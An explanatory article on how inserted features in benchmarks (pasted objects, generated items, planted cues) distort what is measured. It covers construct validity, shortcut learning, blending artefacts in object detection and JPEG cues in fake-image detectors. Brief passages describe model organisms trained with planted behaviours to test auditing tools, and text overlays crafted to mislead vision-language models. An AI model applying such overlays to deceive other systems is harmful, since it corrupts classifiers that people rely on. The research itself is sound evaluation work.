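# Synthetic Artefacts in Benchmarks: When Inserted Features Distort What Is Measured

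## Inserted features and what a benchmark is meant to measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that AI researchers use to compare models or methods. Benchmark builders often add something to their material, for example by pasting an object into a photograph, having a language model write the wrong answers to a question, hiding a fact in a long document, or training a behaviour into a model to see whether an auditing tool finds it. Any such addition is an inserted feature, whether it is intentional or a by-product of editing. Some inserted features are easier for a model or tool to detect than the content the benchmark is about. A high score may then reflect the inserted feature rather than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and a feature that distorts the score in this way is a synthetic artefact.

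### Benchmarks, constructs and validity

A benchmark's construct is the ability or property it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where testers cannot observe a trait such as personality directly and have to infer it from answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon, the paper's word for the construct. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the stored one. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as its shared basis for comparing methods.

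Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct it is meant to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, insisted that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test. One GSM8K score can therefore be good evidence that a model solves school word problems but poor evidence that it reasons well about mathematics in general. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly ignore this distinction and report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of its construct. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity.

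Messick also described "construct-irrelevant easiness", which arises when extraneous clues in the items let some test-takers answer correctly in ways irrelevant to the construct, so that their scores are too high. Its opposite is construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that weak readers fail it. An inserted feature can cause either, because it may give an answer away or hide something the test-taker needs to see.

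### Why builders insert features

Benchmark builders insert features mainly because they then know the correct answer. A builder who adds a dog to a photograph, for example, knows that the dog is there. Real material rarely comes with reliable labels, and adding them by hand is often expensive and error-prone.

Inserting features is also easy and common. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024, 31.2% included items generated by language models, and 47.5% added synthetic examples to enlarge the set. About 40.7% used constructed tasks, such as questions about who believes what in an invented conversation, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Inserted features could distort what these benchmarks measure, but the figures don't show how often that happens, since an invented conversation may test exactly what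 its author wanted to test.

Researchers also insert features to gain experimental control. They can change one thing in a copy of an image and see how a model reacts, whereas real images with and without a feature differ in many other respects too. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, did this with FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. They put a green box into 33% of the training images of one class and switched those images' labels to the other class, so they knew in advance what a network would learn about green boxes. They then made pairs of images with and without the box and compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. This gave them an estimate of the direction in which the box shifts the activations. In one network, the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the actual shift,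 where 1 means an identical direction, compared with 0.56 for an estimate from ordinary subsets of the data. The comparison somewhat favours the pairs, because the "actual shift" is itself the effect of inserting a box.

Even here the control was imperfect, because in one of the images the box hides much of the bird's beak, so the two copies differ in the beak as well as the box. Bareeva and colleagues relied on large numbers of pairs to dilute the effect, which is reasonable when the box covers the beak only occasionally. Adding more items does not average out a side effect that accompanies every insertion.

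### A definition

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) formally defines an artefact as groundwork for a method of tracing predictions back to features of the training data. Let x be an item and y its correct label. Let f(x) be 1 if x has a particular feature and 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution from which the items come, including whatever the construction procedure does to them, and let D* be the distribution of the task we want a model to perform, which is usually impractical to sample directly. The feature is an artefact if f(x) and y correlate in D but not in D*.

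In the original definition, D is the distribution of the training data. The same idea applies to a benchmark if D is instead the distribution that the benchmark's construction procedure produces.

Suppose the task in a benchmark is to decide whether a photograph (x) contains a dog (y). The builder takes 1,000 photographs without dogs and pastes a dog into half of them. Pasting tends to leave a hard outline, and f(x) is 1 when an image has such an outline. Ordinary photographs occasionally have one too, whether or not they contain a dog.

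| | Benchmark (D) | Real photographs (D*) |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a dog that show an outline | 480 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Images without a dog that show an outline | 10 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Accuracy of the rule "an outline means a dog" | 97% | 50% |

The rule involves no knowledge of dogs. The outline has high predictivity on the benchmark, meaning that it reliably indicates the correct label, but none on real photographs. Its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it, is a separate property that the definition does not specify.

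The usual statistical safeguards do not catch this. The error of a model h on n benchmark items is the average

R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together justify reading this average as an estimate of the error on unseen items: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. The dog benchmark could meet all three. Its 3% error would then be a sound estimate of the rule's error on further pasted images, that is, on D. What fails is the inference from D to D*, where the rule's error is 50%. More items would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

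The definition needs adjusting for inserted features because it requires the correlation to vanish in D*, yet many false cues have some value in reality, as water does for recognising ducks. A synthetic artefact is therefore better understood as a feature that the construction procedure creates and that predicts the answer more strongly in the benchmark than in the real task.

This also means that nobody can identify an artefact without first deciding what the real task is. Some film reviews in the IMDB collection contain a rating such as "8/10", which Pezeshkpour and colleagues count as an artefact because they take the task to be judging sentiment from prose. If the task were only to sort a website's reviews, the rating would be good evidence. In an image example from Bareeva and colleagues, the stripes of a hurdle are a false cue for recognising horses, but stripes are the right cue for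 telling a zebra from a horse. Messick called the question of what is irrelevant to a construct "tricky and contentious", and it still is for broad constructs such as reasoning.

### Conspicuous targets, telltale traces and overstated cues

Insertions distort scores in three ways that call for different evidence and different repairs.

A conspicuous target is an inserted item that the model or tool is supposed to find, but that stands out far more than its real counterpart would. An example is a sentence about a dentist's appointment in the middle of a long treatise on whaling. The intended signal, which is the content a model must use for its score to reflect the construct, is what the sentence says in relation to the question, but a model can also find the sentence because it is out of place. The same concern applies to model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a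 known behaviour so that they can test tools for detecting such behaviours. If the training makes the behaviour cruder or more uniform than one that develops unprompted, a tool's success with the model organism is weak evidence that it would detect the unprompted behaviour.

A telltale trace is a mark that the insertion leaves behind and that differs between right and wrong answers, such as the outline around the pasted dog. In text, the trace can be a builder's habit of phrasing that gives away hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ only slightly from the right one. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, looked for such word patterns in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, several of which consist of items that a program generated by rule. They trained simple classifiers on features such as counts of single words and adjacent word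 pairs. On some benchmarks these classifiers predicted the correct labels far better than chance, although they cannot do causal or legal reasoning; on others they did no better than guessing.

Some benchmarks include a false cue on purpose because they are meant to measure resistance to false cues, but the cue can be overstated. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most water birds over water and most land birds over land. The score is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst, typically birds on the "wrong" background. The cue is very strong, and a training method that copes well with it may not be the best choice for the milder cues in ordinary data.

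A benchmark's builder has to check whether a planted cue is too strong. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a statistic, K, to measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the cue. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on the rarer groups, to reduce its reliance on the cue. To compute K, they divide the likelihood that the reweighted model gives to the correct labels in the worst-performing group by the likelihood that the ordinary model gives to them, then take the logarithm. K rose when they strengthened the correlation between bird and background in Waterbirds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

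Waterbirds has a K of 1.32. NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings, has a K of −0.47, so the false cue there hardly matters. But CelebA, a set of ordinary portraits of celebrities, has a K of 2.39, well above that of Waterbirds. Real data can therefore contain stronger false cues than a benchmark builder would insert, and whether a benchmark overstates the strength of a false cue depends on the particular data it is meant to represent.

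### Present in the data, or used by the model

Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, is the standard example of right answers that depend on an unnoticed cue. He performed for German audiences in the early twentieth century, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, found that the horse started tapping when the questioner leaned forward to watch and stopped when the questioner involuntarily jerked his head up at the correct number. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Hans solved 2 of 21 problems when everyone present except the questioner knew the answers.

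Pfungst noticed that the head movement coincided with the right answer. When he separated the two, the horse followed the movement, which showed that it was using the cue. Likewise, an artefact may be present in a benchmark's data without affecting a given model. It becomes a shortcut, a way to the right answer that bypasses the intended signal, only if the model uses it. Bell and colleagues note, for example, that a model that processes images in greyscale gains nothing from coloured digits whose colour predicts the label.

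Researchers can show that an artefact exists without running the model under test. They can train a probe, a simple classifier used to test whether some information can be read from the data, or run a partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each item and should score at chance if the missing part is needed. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

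Showing that a model uses the artefact requires an intervention. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 film reviews that contained a rating and altered only the rating. Deleting it changed the predicted sentiment in 9% of the reviews. Replacing it with its mirror image, so that a 9 became a 1, changed the prediction in 34%, and replacing it with the most misleading rating possible changed it in 38%. The classifier clearly used the ratings, but in most reviews even the most misleading rating did not change its prediction.

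The evidence is thinner for the word patterns in multiple-choice benchmarks. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared how 44 language models performed on items that the word-based classifier got right and items it got wrong. Where the patterns were strong, many models did better on the items the classifier got right. But some models showed no such gap despite strong patterns, and others showed a gap where the patterns were weak. Pacchiardi and colleagues rightly call their findings inconclusive, since items that are easy for the classifier may also be easy for other reasons.

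### Artefacts and leaked test data

Scores can also be too high because test items or their answers were in a model's training data, which researchers call leakage or contamination. (Some also use "leakage" for a data column that gives away the label, which is closer to an artefact.) Messick treated leakage and artefacts as related problems, because a reading test is too easy both for a pupil who already knows the passage and for one who spots a clue in the wording. But leakage violates the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, that the test data be independent of the model, whereas an artefact can distort the score of a model that has never seen a test item.

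A practical way to separate them is to rebuild the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues recreated ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, by following the original collection procedure, to see whether years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the scores. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking held and the newer models lost less, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how the images had been collected rather than to repeated use of the old test set. Fresh items remove the benefit of having memorised the old ones, but they don't remove an artefact of the construction procedure, because following the same procedure reproduces it.

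## Why a model follows the inserted feature

A network trained on the pasted dog photographs could learn to recognise dogs or outlines, and either would give it a low error on those images. The outline's high predictivity is one reason for a network to learn it. But networks sometimes rely on a less predictive cue when the same data contain a better one, so predictivity can't be the whole explanation. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) argue that availability matters too. They built artificial datasets in which they varied predictivity and availability independently, and measured which feature the trained networks used.

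### Two hidden features

Every item in these datasets comes from two hidden numbers: a core feature z_c, which plays the part of the intended signal, and a shortcut feature z_s. The label y is +1 or −1. Each feature zᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean yμᵢ and variance 1, so it tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when the label is −1. Its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

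ρᵢ = Pr(y = sign(zᵢ)) = Φ(μᵢ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.90 requires a μ of about 1.28, and a predictivity of 0.85 requires about 1.04.

In the main experiments the features also have a covariance of 0.6 within each class, so their information partly overlaps. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut and is right about 91% of the time. A classifier that used only the shortcut would still be right 85% of the time, so an ordinary test set would show a gap of only about six percentage points between the two classifiers.

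The network does not receive z_s and z_c themselves. Hermann and colleagues turn each feature into a vector of 100 numbers,

eᵢ = αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ,

where wᵢ is a random direction of length 1, and add the two vectors to get the input x = e_s + e_c. The factor αᵢ is the feature's amplification. If α_s is 64 and α_c is 1, a change in the shortcut moves the input 64 times as far as an equal change in the core feature. Amplification represents a feature that varies over a large range or appears many times in the input. It makes the feature more available but leaves its predictivity unchanged, because multiplying a number by a positive factor does not alter its sign.

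The other source of availability in this account is nesting (ηᵢ), the number of random nonlinear layers a feature's vector passes through before it reaches the input. At ηᵢ = 0, a network can recover the feature with a weighted sum. Each added layer keeps the information but makes it harder to recover.

After training, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on 900 probe items that covered the combinations of z_s and z_c evenly, including those in which the two features point to opposite labels. They defined a model's reliance on the shortcut as

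reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷⱼ sign(z_s,ⱼ)| − |Σ ŷⱼ sign(z_c,ⱼ)| ),

where n is the number of probe items and ŷⱼ is the model's decision on item j, coded as 1 or 0. A model that follows only the shortcut has a reliance of 1, one that follows only the core feature has −1, and one that follows both equally has 0. The shortcut bias is the difference from the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

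The subtraction is necessary because some use of the shortcut is statistically justified. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a model that used both features equally would have a bias of about 0.67. A positive bias means the model gives the shortcut too much weight, though not necessarily more than it gives the core feature.

### What the trained networks used

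Each training set had 3,200 items. Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9, varied the shortcut's predictivity up to the same value, and amplified the shortcut up to 64 times as strongly as the core feature. They trained multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers, and averaged the results over ten runs. The standard network had eight layers and used ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero.

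When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The patterns were similar when the covariance was changed from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8.

In a test with an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. In two-layer networks with equally predictive features and a ratio of 32, the nonlinear functions ReLU and tanh both produced more bias than a linear function. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias. In a separate experiment with equal amplification, networks favoured a feature with little nesting over a deeply nested one, although Hermann and colleagues ran that test only three times per setting.

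Hermann and colleagues' image experiment is closer to what benchmark builders do. Each image contained a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut feature and the square's colour encoded the core feature, so an object's size carried no information about the label. They kept the square the same size, enlarged the circle from 400 pixels to up to 2,000, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers, from scratch. When the two colours were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards it even though its colour predicted the label less well than the square's. The number of pixels a feature covers can therefore affect whether a network uses it, which matters for any benchmark in which the builder chooses how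 large to paste an object.

### What the theory proves

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from the labels of training inputs that resemble it. The neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's architecture, is the measure of resemblance. Hermann and colleagues calculated how much the prediction function changes when the amplification of each feature changes slightly, and compared the results for the two features.

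A linear network is equally sensitive to the shortcut and the core feature, whatever their amplification. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut when α_s μ_s is larger than α_c μ_c. If the features are equally predictive, it is always more sensitive to the more amplified one. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the core feature, it becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

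The proof covers two-layer networks of unlimited width and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It also assumes that the items of each class lie close together, which does not fit the experiments well. A predictivity of 0.9 requires the spread within a class to be nearly as large as the class mean, and with a very small spread both features would predict the label almost perfectly. The difference between the sensitivities appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. Hermann and colleagues describe the bias as inevitable for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but an approximation of this kind cannot support so strong a claim, and the experiments are better evidence for the bias than the proof is.

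The assumption about spread also hides a way in which linear networks can come to depend on a shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study data that form clusters, with most items in clusters that share the shortcut and few in clusters that contradict it. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other, the weight that a trained linear network gives to a cluster's direction has the magnitude

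w = πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters hold 45% of the items each, two hold 5% each, and m is 1. If v is 1, a large cluster's direction gets a weight of 0.31 and a small cluster's gets 0.05. If v is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. With almost no spread, the imbalance in the data has little effect on the finished network, and with a realistic spread it has a large one.

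The two papers are compatible because Hermann and colleagues changed how strongly a feature appears in each item, whereas Lim and colleagues changed how many items have it. Builders who insert a feature often change both, because they apply the same edit at full strength to most items of one class.

### Simplicity and the amount of data

Availability is closely related to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions when several fit the data. Researchers disagree about what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions that include having few straight pieces in the decision boundary, varying slowly with the input, needing few parameters and having a short description. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases. The concept of availability lets researchers avoid choosing between these definitions, but it could easily become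 circular, since any feature a network uses must have been available in some sense. Hermann and colleagues avoid this problem by setting amplification and nesting before training.

Description length also gives a measure that does not depend on seeing what the network does. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule p, apart from a constant, is

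L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training items, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A simple shortcut has a small L and a larger D. It therefore tends to win when data are scarce, and a more accurate but more complex rule wins once N is large enough.

The dog benchmark shows how slow this can be. The rule "an outline means a dog" leaves about 0.19 bits of uncertainty per label, given the proportions of outlines among images with and without a dog. Over 1,000 images that is 192 bits, so a perfect dog recogniser would give a shorter total description of rule and labels only if it took less than 192 bits more to describe than the outline rule. If it took 10,000 bits more, about 52,000 images would be needed before its total was shorter.

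Marty and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits with two added features, a colour that correlated with the label and a watermark in the last column of pixels. The watermark came from a bank of random patterns that differed between parts of the data. It could be highly predictive, but a network could exploit it only by memorising the patterns, so the theory predicts that networks will ignore it until they have a lot of data. The researchers report that networks switched between features in the predicted order. An inserted feature is therefore not highly available merely because it is artificial, since a network learns one fixed watermark more easily than hundreds of different ones.

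The type of network also matters. Paren compared small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with MLPs. The feature was whether an odd or even number of certain bits in a string are 1, and the network had to learn which bits count. Longer strings make this feature less available, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive. Transformers did better than MLPs when predictivity was low but worse when availability was low. This agrees with *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), which reports that transformers tend to learn simpler functions of this kind than LSTMs, an older architecture for processing sequences.

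In one of Paren's tests, a perfectly predictive feature competed with five weak ones that were right 60% of the time. With 8,000 training items, both the transformers and the MLPs had trouble in most settings using the perfect feature once it reached 10 bits, although both had reliably learned a 16-bit feature when it was the only one. The weak features may have crowded out the perfect one because they were easier to learn. But availability alone would not predict that the networks did best when the weak features were shortest and so most available. The comparison between architectures is also rough, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and used different training settings.

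### Why inserted features tend to be available

Builders usually make the insertion clear enough to guarantee the label. They paste an object large enough to be recognisable, state a planted fact in a complete sentence, or train a behaviour into a model with many similar examples. These choices tend to raise amplification, because the feature covers more of the input or recurs more often. Using one procedure throughout also keeps the feature simple, because the same edge, template or phrase recurs across items and a short rule can detect it.

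Lim and colleagues measured the effect of size. They put a square patch in the corner of most images of the digits 0 to 4 but only 5% of images of 5 to 9, and enlarged it from one to seven pixels a side. Larger patches had greater availability, which they calculated as the degree to which the patch-based label matched the directions that the network learns fastest.

Real features can also be large, regular and simple, as the backgrounds of ordinary photographs often are. Constructing the benchmark adds the link between the feature and the answer, as with the outlines around the pasted dogs.

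Shortcut bias, as Hermann and colleagues define it, is not the right measure for every artefact. They study shortcuts that are less predictive than the core feature, so relying heavily on the shortcut is a statistical mistake. But an artefact can be more predictive in the benchmark than anything a model could learn about the real content. The optimal classifier for that benchmark would then rely on the artefact, and a model that did the same would have a shortcut bias near zero even though its score measured nothing of interest. Availability matters most for weaker artefacts, which a statistically ideal learner would mostly disregard.

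### Models trained elsewhere

All these experiments concern networks trained on data that contain the shortcut. The same is true of a classifier fitted to a benchmark's training set, or a probe that an auditing tool learns from labelled examples. Most current benchmarks instead test a model that has finished training, so it cannot learn from thousands of labelled items that an outline indicates a dog in this benchmark.

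An inserted feature can change a model's answers if earlier training has taught the model to respond to that feature. Whether this response raises or lowers the model's score depends on the benchmark. For example, a language model that tends to choose the longest option will score higher if the benchmark's builder wrote longer correct answers, and lower if the builder wrote longer wrong ones.

Hermann and colleagues give some evidence that a feature's availability still affects how much a network relies on it after earlier training. They froze a network already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to classify birds on planted backgrounds. Changes that made the background less available still led the network to rely more on the bird. The earlier training moderated the effects, and the new layer learned from the data, so this case lies between a network trained from scratch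 and a finished model.

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) tested finished vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on the task. They added text and graphics to the photographs the models classified. These additions often changed the classification, even when the added text did not name the wrong class. Text had the strongest effect, followed by graphics containing text, then graphics without text.

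An added item can also mislead a model simply by covering something important. To rule this out, Qraitem and colleagues masked the same area of each photograph and counted only images that the model still classified correctly. This control is better than the one available for the green box and the bird's beak because it removes images in which the covered area was essential.

Qraitem and colleagues attribute the effect to web training data, where logos are common and captions often repeat words visible in the picture. The explanation is plausible, though their evidence is indirect. A model trained on more carefully filtered data was only slightly less affected, but the filtering was not designed to remove text or logos. Because they searched for additions that worked well, their success rates do not indicate how often an arbitrary insertion would change an answer.

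The clearest evidence on how language models use cues comes from Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, to compare things such as the lengths of two rivers, and separately asked for the individual figures to see what each model knew. The models' direct answers were right considerably less often than comparisons based on their own figures would have been.

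To find out what else influenced the answers, Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced set of questions in which four factors varied independently: which item came first, which was more popular, which had a name associated with words like "longest", and whether the model's own figures were in the right order. This kept the effect of one factor from being mistaken for that of another. For each factor, they divided a model's accuracy when the factor favoured the right answer by its accuracy when it did not. A ratio of 1 means the factor had no effect.

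| Factor | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | Almost 2 for one small model, and the strongest shortcut in every model |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words for large values | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own figures | Around 1.5 for the largest models |

The order of mention is an extremely available feature, but it predicted nothing in the balanced set, so the models must have already had a tendency to respond to it before they were tested. For the smallest models, a simple classifier using only the surface cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did.

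The larger models used their figures more, particularly when those figures were reliable, and asking for written reasoning before the answer made models of every size use them more. Greater capability may therefore reduce this kind of dependence, but not for every cue. Qraitem and colleagues found that larger image encoders were more susceptible to added text, probably because they read it better. Lehmann and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so their ratios may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

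Other recent work suggests that language models respond to many incidental features. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had language models compare pairs of names and pairs of numbers, and found that many surface features appeared in the chosen item more or less often than chance would explain. These features correlate with each other, so the frequencies alone do not show which of them influenced the choice. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that the outputs of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa depend on a small part of their input. This dependence would increase the influence of a conspicuous insertion within that part and reduce it elsewhere.

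How these responses arise during training is less certain. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that a language model can often predict a text from its phrases, template or style, and that a low training error on an example indicates that the model has found the easiest of these features. A low error could equally mean that the example is easy to understand. The argument extends the idea of availability to language model training, but nobody can set the amplification of a phrase in a web-sized collection the way Hermann and colleagues set it in their vectors.

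## Traces of pasting, generation and simulation

Every way of producing data leaves marks in it. A pasted object has an edge, a generated picture comes in whatever file format its generator writes, and simulated network traffic has the regularity of the program that produced it. Benchmark builders seldom intend these marks and often can't see or hear them. In several cases, the clearest sign of such a mark was that a method far too simple for the task did well.

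### The edge of a pasted object

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, wanted to train detectors to find particular household items, such as one brand of cereal, without photographing and labelling thousands of kitchens. They started with photographs of each item from many angles. A network predicted which pixels belonged to the item, and a program copied those pixels onto randomly chosen photographs of indoor scenes. The program also rotated the items and let them overlap or run off the edge of the picture. Because the program had placed each item, it could label the item with a box without human help.

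Pasting an item into a scene can leave visible traces at the border of the cut-out. The item and the scene come from different photographs, so colour, brightness and sharpness can change abruptly from one pixel to the next, and an imprecise cut-out can include a sliver of the old background. A detector relies mainly on small regions of an image, and these abrupt changes produce distinctive responses in its network. Like the outlines around the pasted dogs, the borders mark every target in the training images, but they are absent from real kitchens. A detector that learns to rely on them learns less about the items' appearance and finds real items less reliably.

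Blending methods soften the border. Dwibedi and colleagues trained the same detector on images blended in different ways and tested it on real photographs of kitchens containing 11 of the items. *DeePaste* (Kassel and Werman, 2021) repeated the comparison and added inpainting, in which a narrow band around the border is erased and a network fills it in. The scores are mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the items and makes fewer false detections.

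| Blending in the training images | Dwibedi and colleagues | Kassel and Werman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Gaussian blurring of the edge | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Inpainted border | – | 73.7 |
| A mixture of methods | 72.4 | – |
| The same scene rendered with each method | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| The same, with inpainting as one of the methods | – | 77.8 |

Rendering the same scene with several blending methods raised the score by about 8 points over no blending. Showing the detector the same items in the same places with different borders is meant to teach it to ignore border style. However, most of the gain came from using a mixture of methods, and repeating the scenes added only 1.3 points. The benefit also varied between items. The score rose from 38.7 to 62.9 for a can of Pringles but fell slightly for a box of cereal.

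A smooth border isn't enough by itself. Poisson blending smooths the change in brightness between the item and the scene, yet it gave the worst results in both studies. For a bag of rice, it lowered the score from 57.7 to 20.7. Kassel and Werman observed that it often hides large parts of the item, so it can damage the intended signal while removing the artefact.

Dwibedi and colleagues inferred from the effect of blending on the scores that detectors learn the border, but blurring and Poisson blending alter more than the border. The inpainting result is better evidence because that method changes only a narrow band, leaving the rest of the item and the scene unchanged, and it still raised the score by 8.5 points. When Dwibedi and colleagues also pasted in distractor objects, which the detector was not supposed to report, the score rose from 73.7 to 76.2. This also suggests that detectors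 learn the border, since a pasted border no longer guaranteed a target, although the extra clutter may also have made the scenes more like real kitchens.

In these experiments, the training images contained the artefact and the test images were real, so a detector that learned the artefact scored lower. If the test images had also contained pasted items, the border would have helped there too, and the detector trained without blending might have looked best.

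### Synthetic training images in 2026

Some researchers now make the background with an image generator but still paste in the object. In *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht (2026) trained a detector for car-body parts on 200 synthetic images. For half of them, a vision-language model described photographs of the real setting, and an image generator used the descriptions to create a new version of a computer-rendered scene. A program then pasted the original parts back on top, which kept their labels valid.

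The resulting detector scored 0.739 on real photographs, compared with 0.697 for one trained only on plain renders. (Both scores use a stricter version of mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.) Araya-Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that their pasting can cause jumps in lighting, shadow and colour at the border. They name two families of blending methods that could reduce these jumps but tested neither. They saw no gross flaws in the sample images they looked at, but say a formal assessment would need a labelled collection of composites, which they don't have.

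Looking at the images is a weak check, since the flaws that greatly reduced the performance of Dwibedi and colleagues' detectors were also subtle. Because the test photographs are real, a border artefact can't have inflated the 0.739 score, but it may have lowered it. Such an artefact also can't easily explain why descriptions of the real setting scored higher than unrelated ones (0.731), because both versions used the same pasting. That difference comes from single training runs and could be chance.

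Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use the builder's knowledge of where each pixel came from. Let M be a mask that is 1 on the target object and 0 elsewhere, and let f(x) be the model's score for the correct class. The gradient ∇f(x) measures how much that score would change if each pixel changed slightly. During training, they add the penalty

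L = ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The penalty is large when the score depends on pixels outside the object, so the model learns to rely less on the background, on other objects and on any traces of editing there. Nagano and colleagues report that the method works for locating objects, locating actions in video and classifying images.

The penalty can't remove every trace of the construction. It covers the outer side of a pasted border but not the inner side or marks within the object, such as a difference in sharpness. The mask is also only an estimate when an image generator has edited the background. Nagano and colleagues compare the images before and after editing and treat every pixel that changed by less than an automatically chosen threshold as part of the target. A faint mark left by the generator across the whole picture could therefore count as part of the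 target.

### File format and size in fake-image detection

For detectors of AI-generated images, the traces that image generators leave are the intended signal, and the artefacts come from how the images were collected and stored.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined six common datasets for detecting generated images. Almost all the real images were JPEG files, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint marks. The generated images were PNG files, which keep all the detail. A detector could therefore do well by recognising JPEG compression.

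Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors did this on GenImage, which combines real photographs from ImageNet with pictures from eight generators. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on pictures from one generator at a time and tested it on all eight. When they compressed the generated test images even lightly, the detectors classified many more of them as real. But compression could also have destroyed the generators' own traces, in which case the result would not be evidence about the artefact.

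They therefore tested real photographs that had never undergone JPEG compression. Because the photographs were real, they contained no generator traces for compression to destroy. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of them as real. This rose to 94.8% after light compression, at a quality setting of 95, and to 100% at a setting of 60. The improvement is strong evidence that the detector used the artefact.

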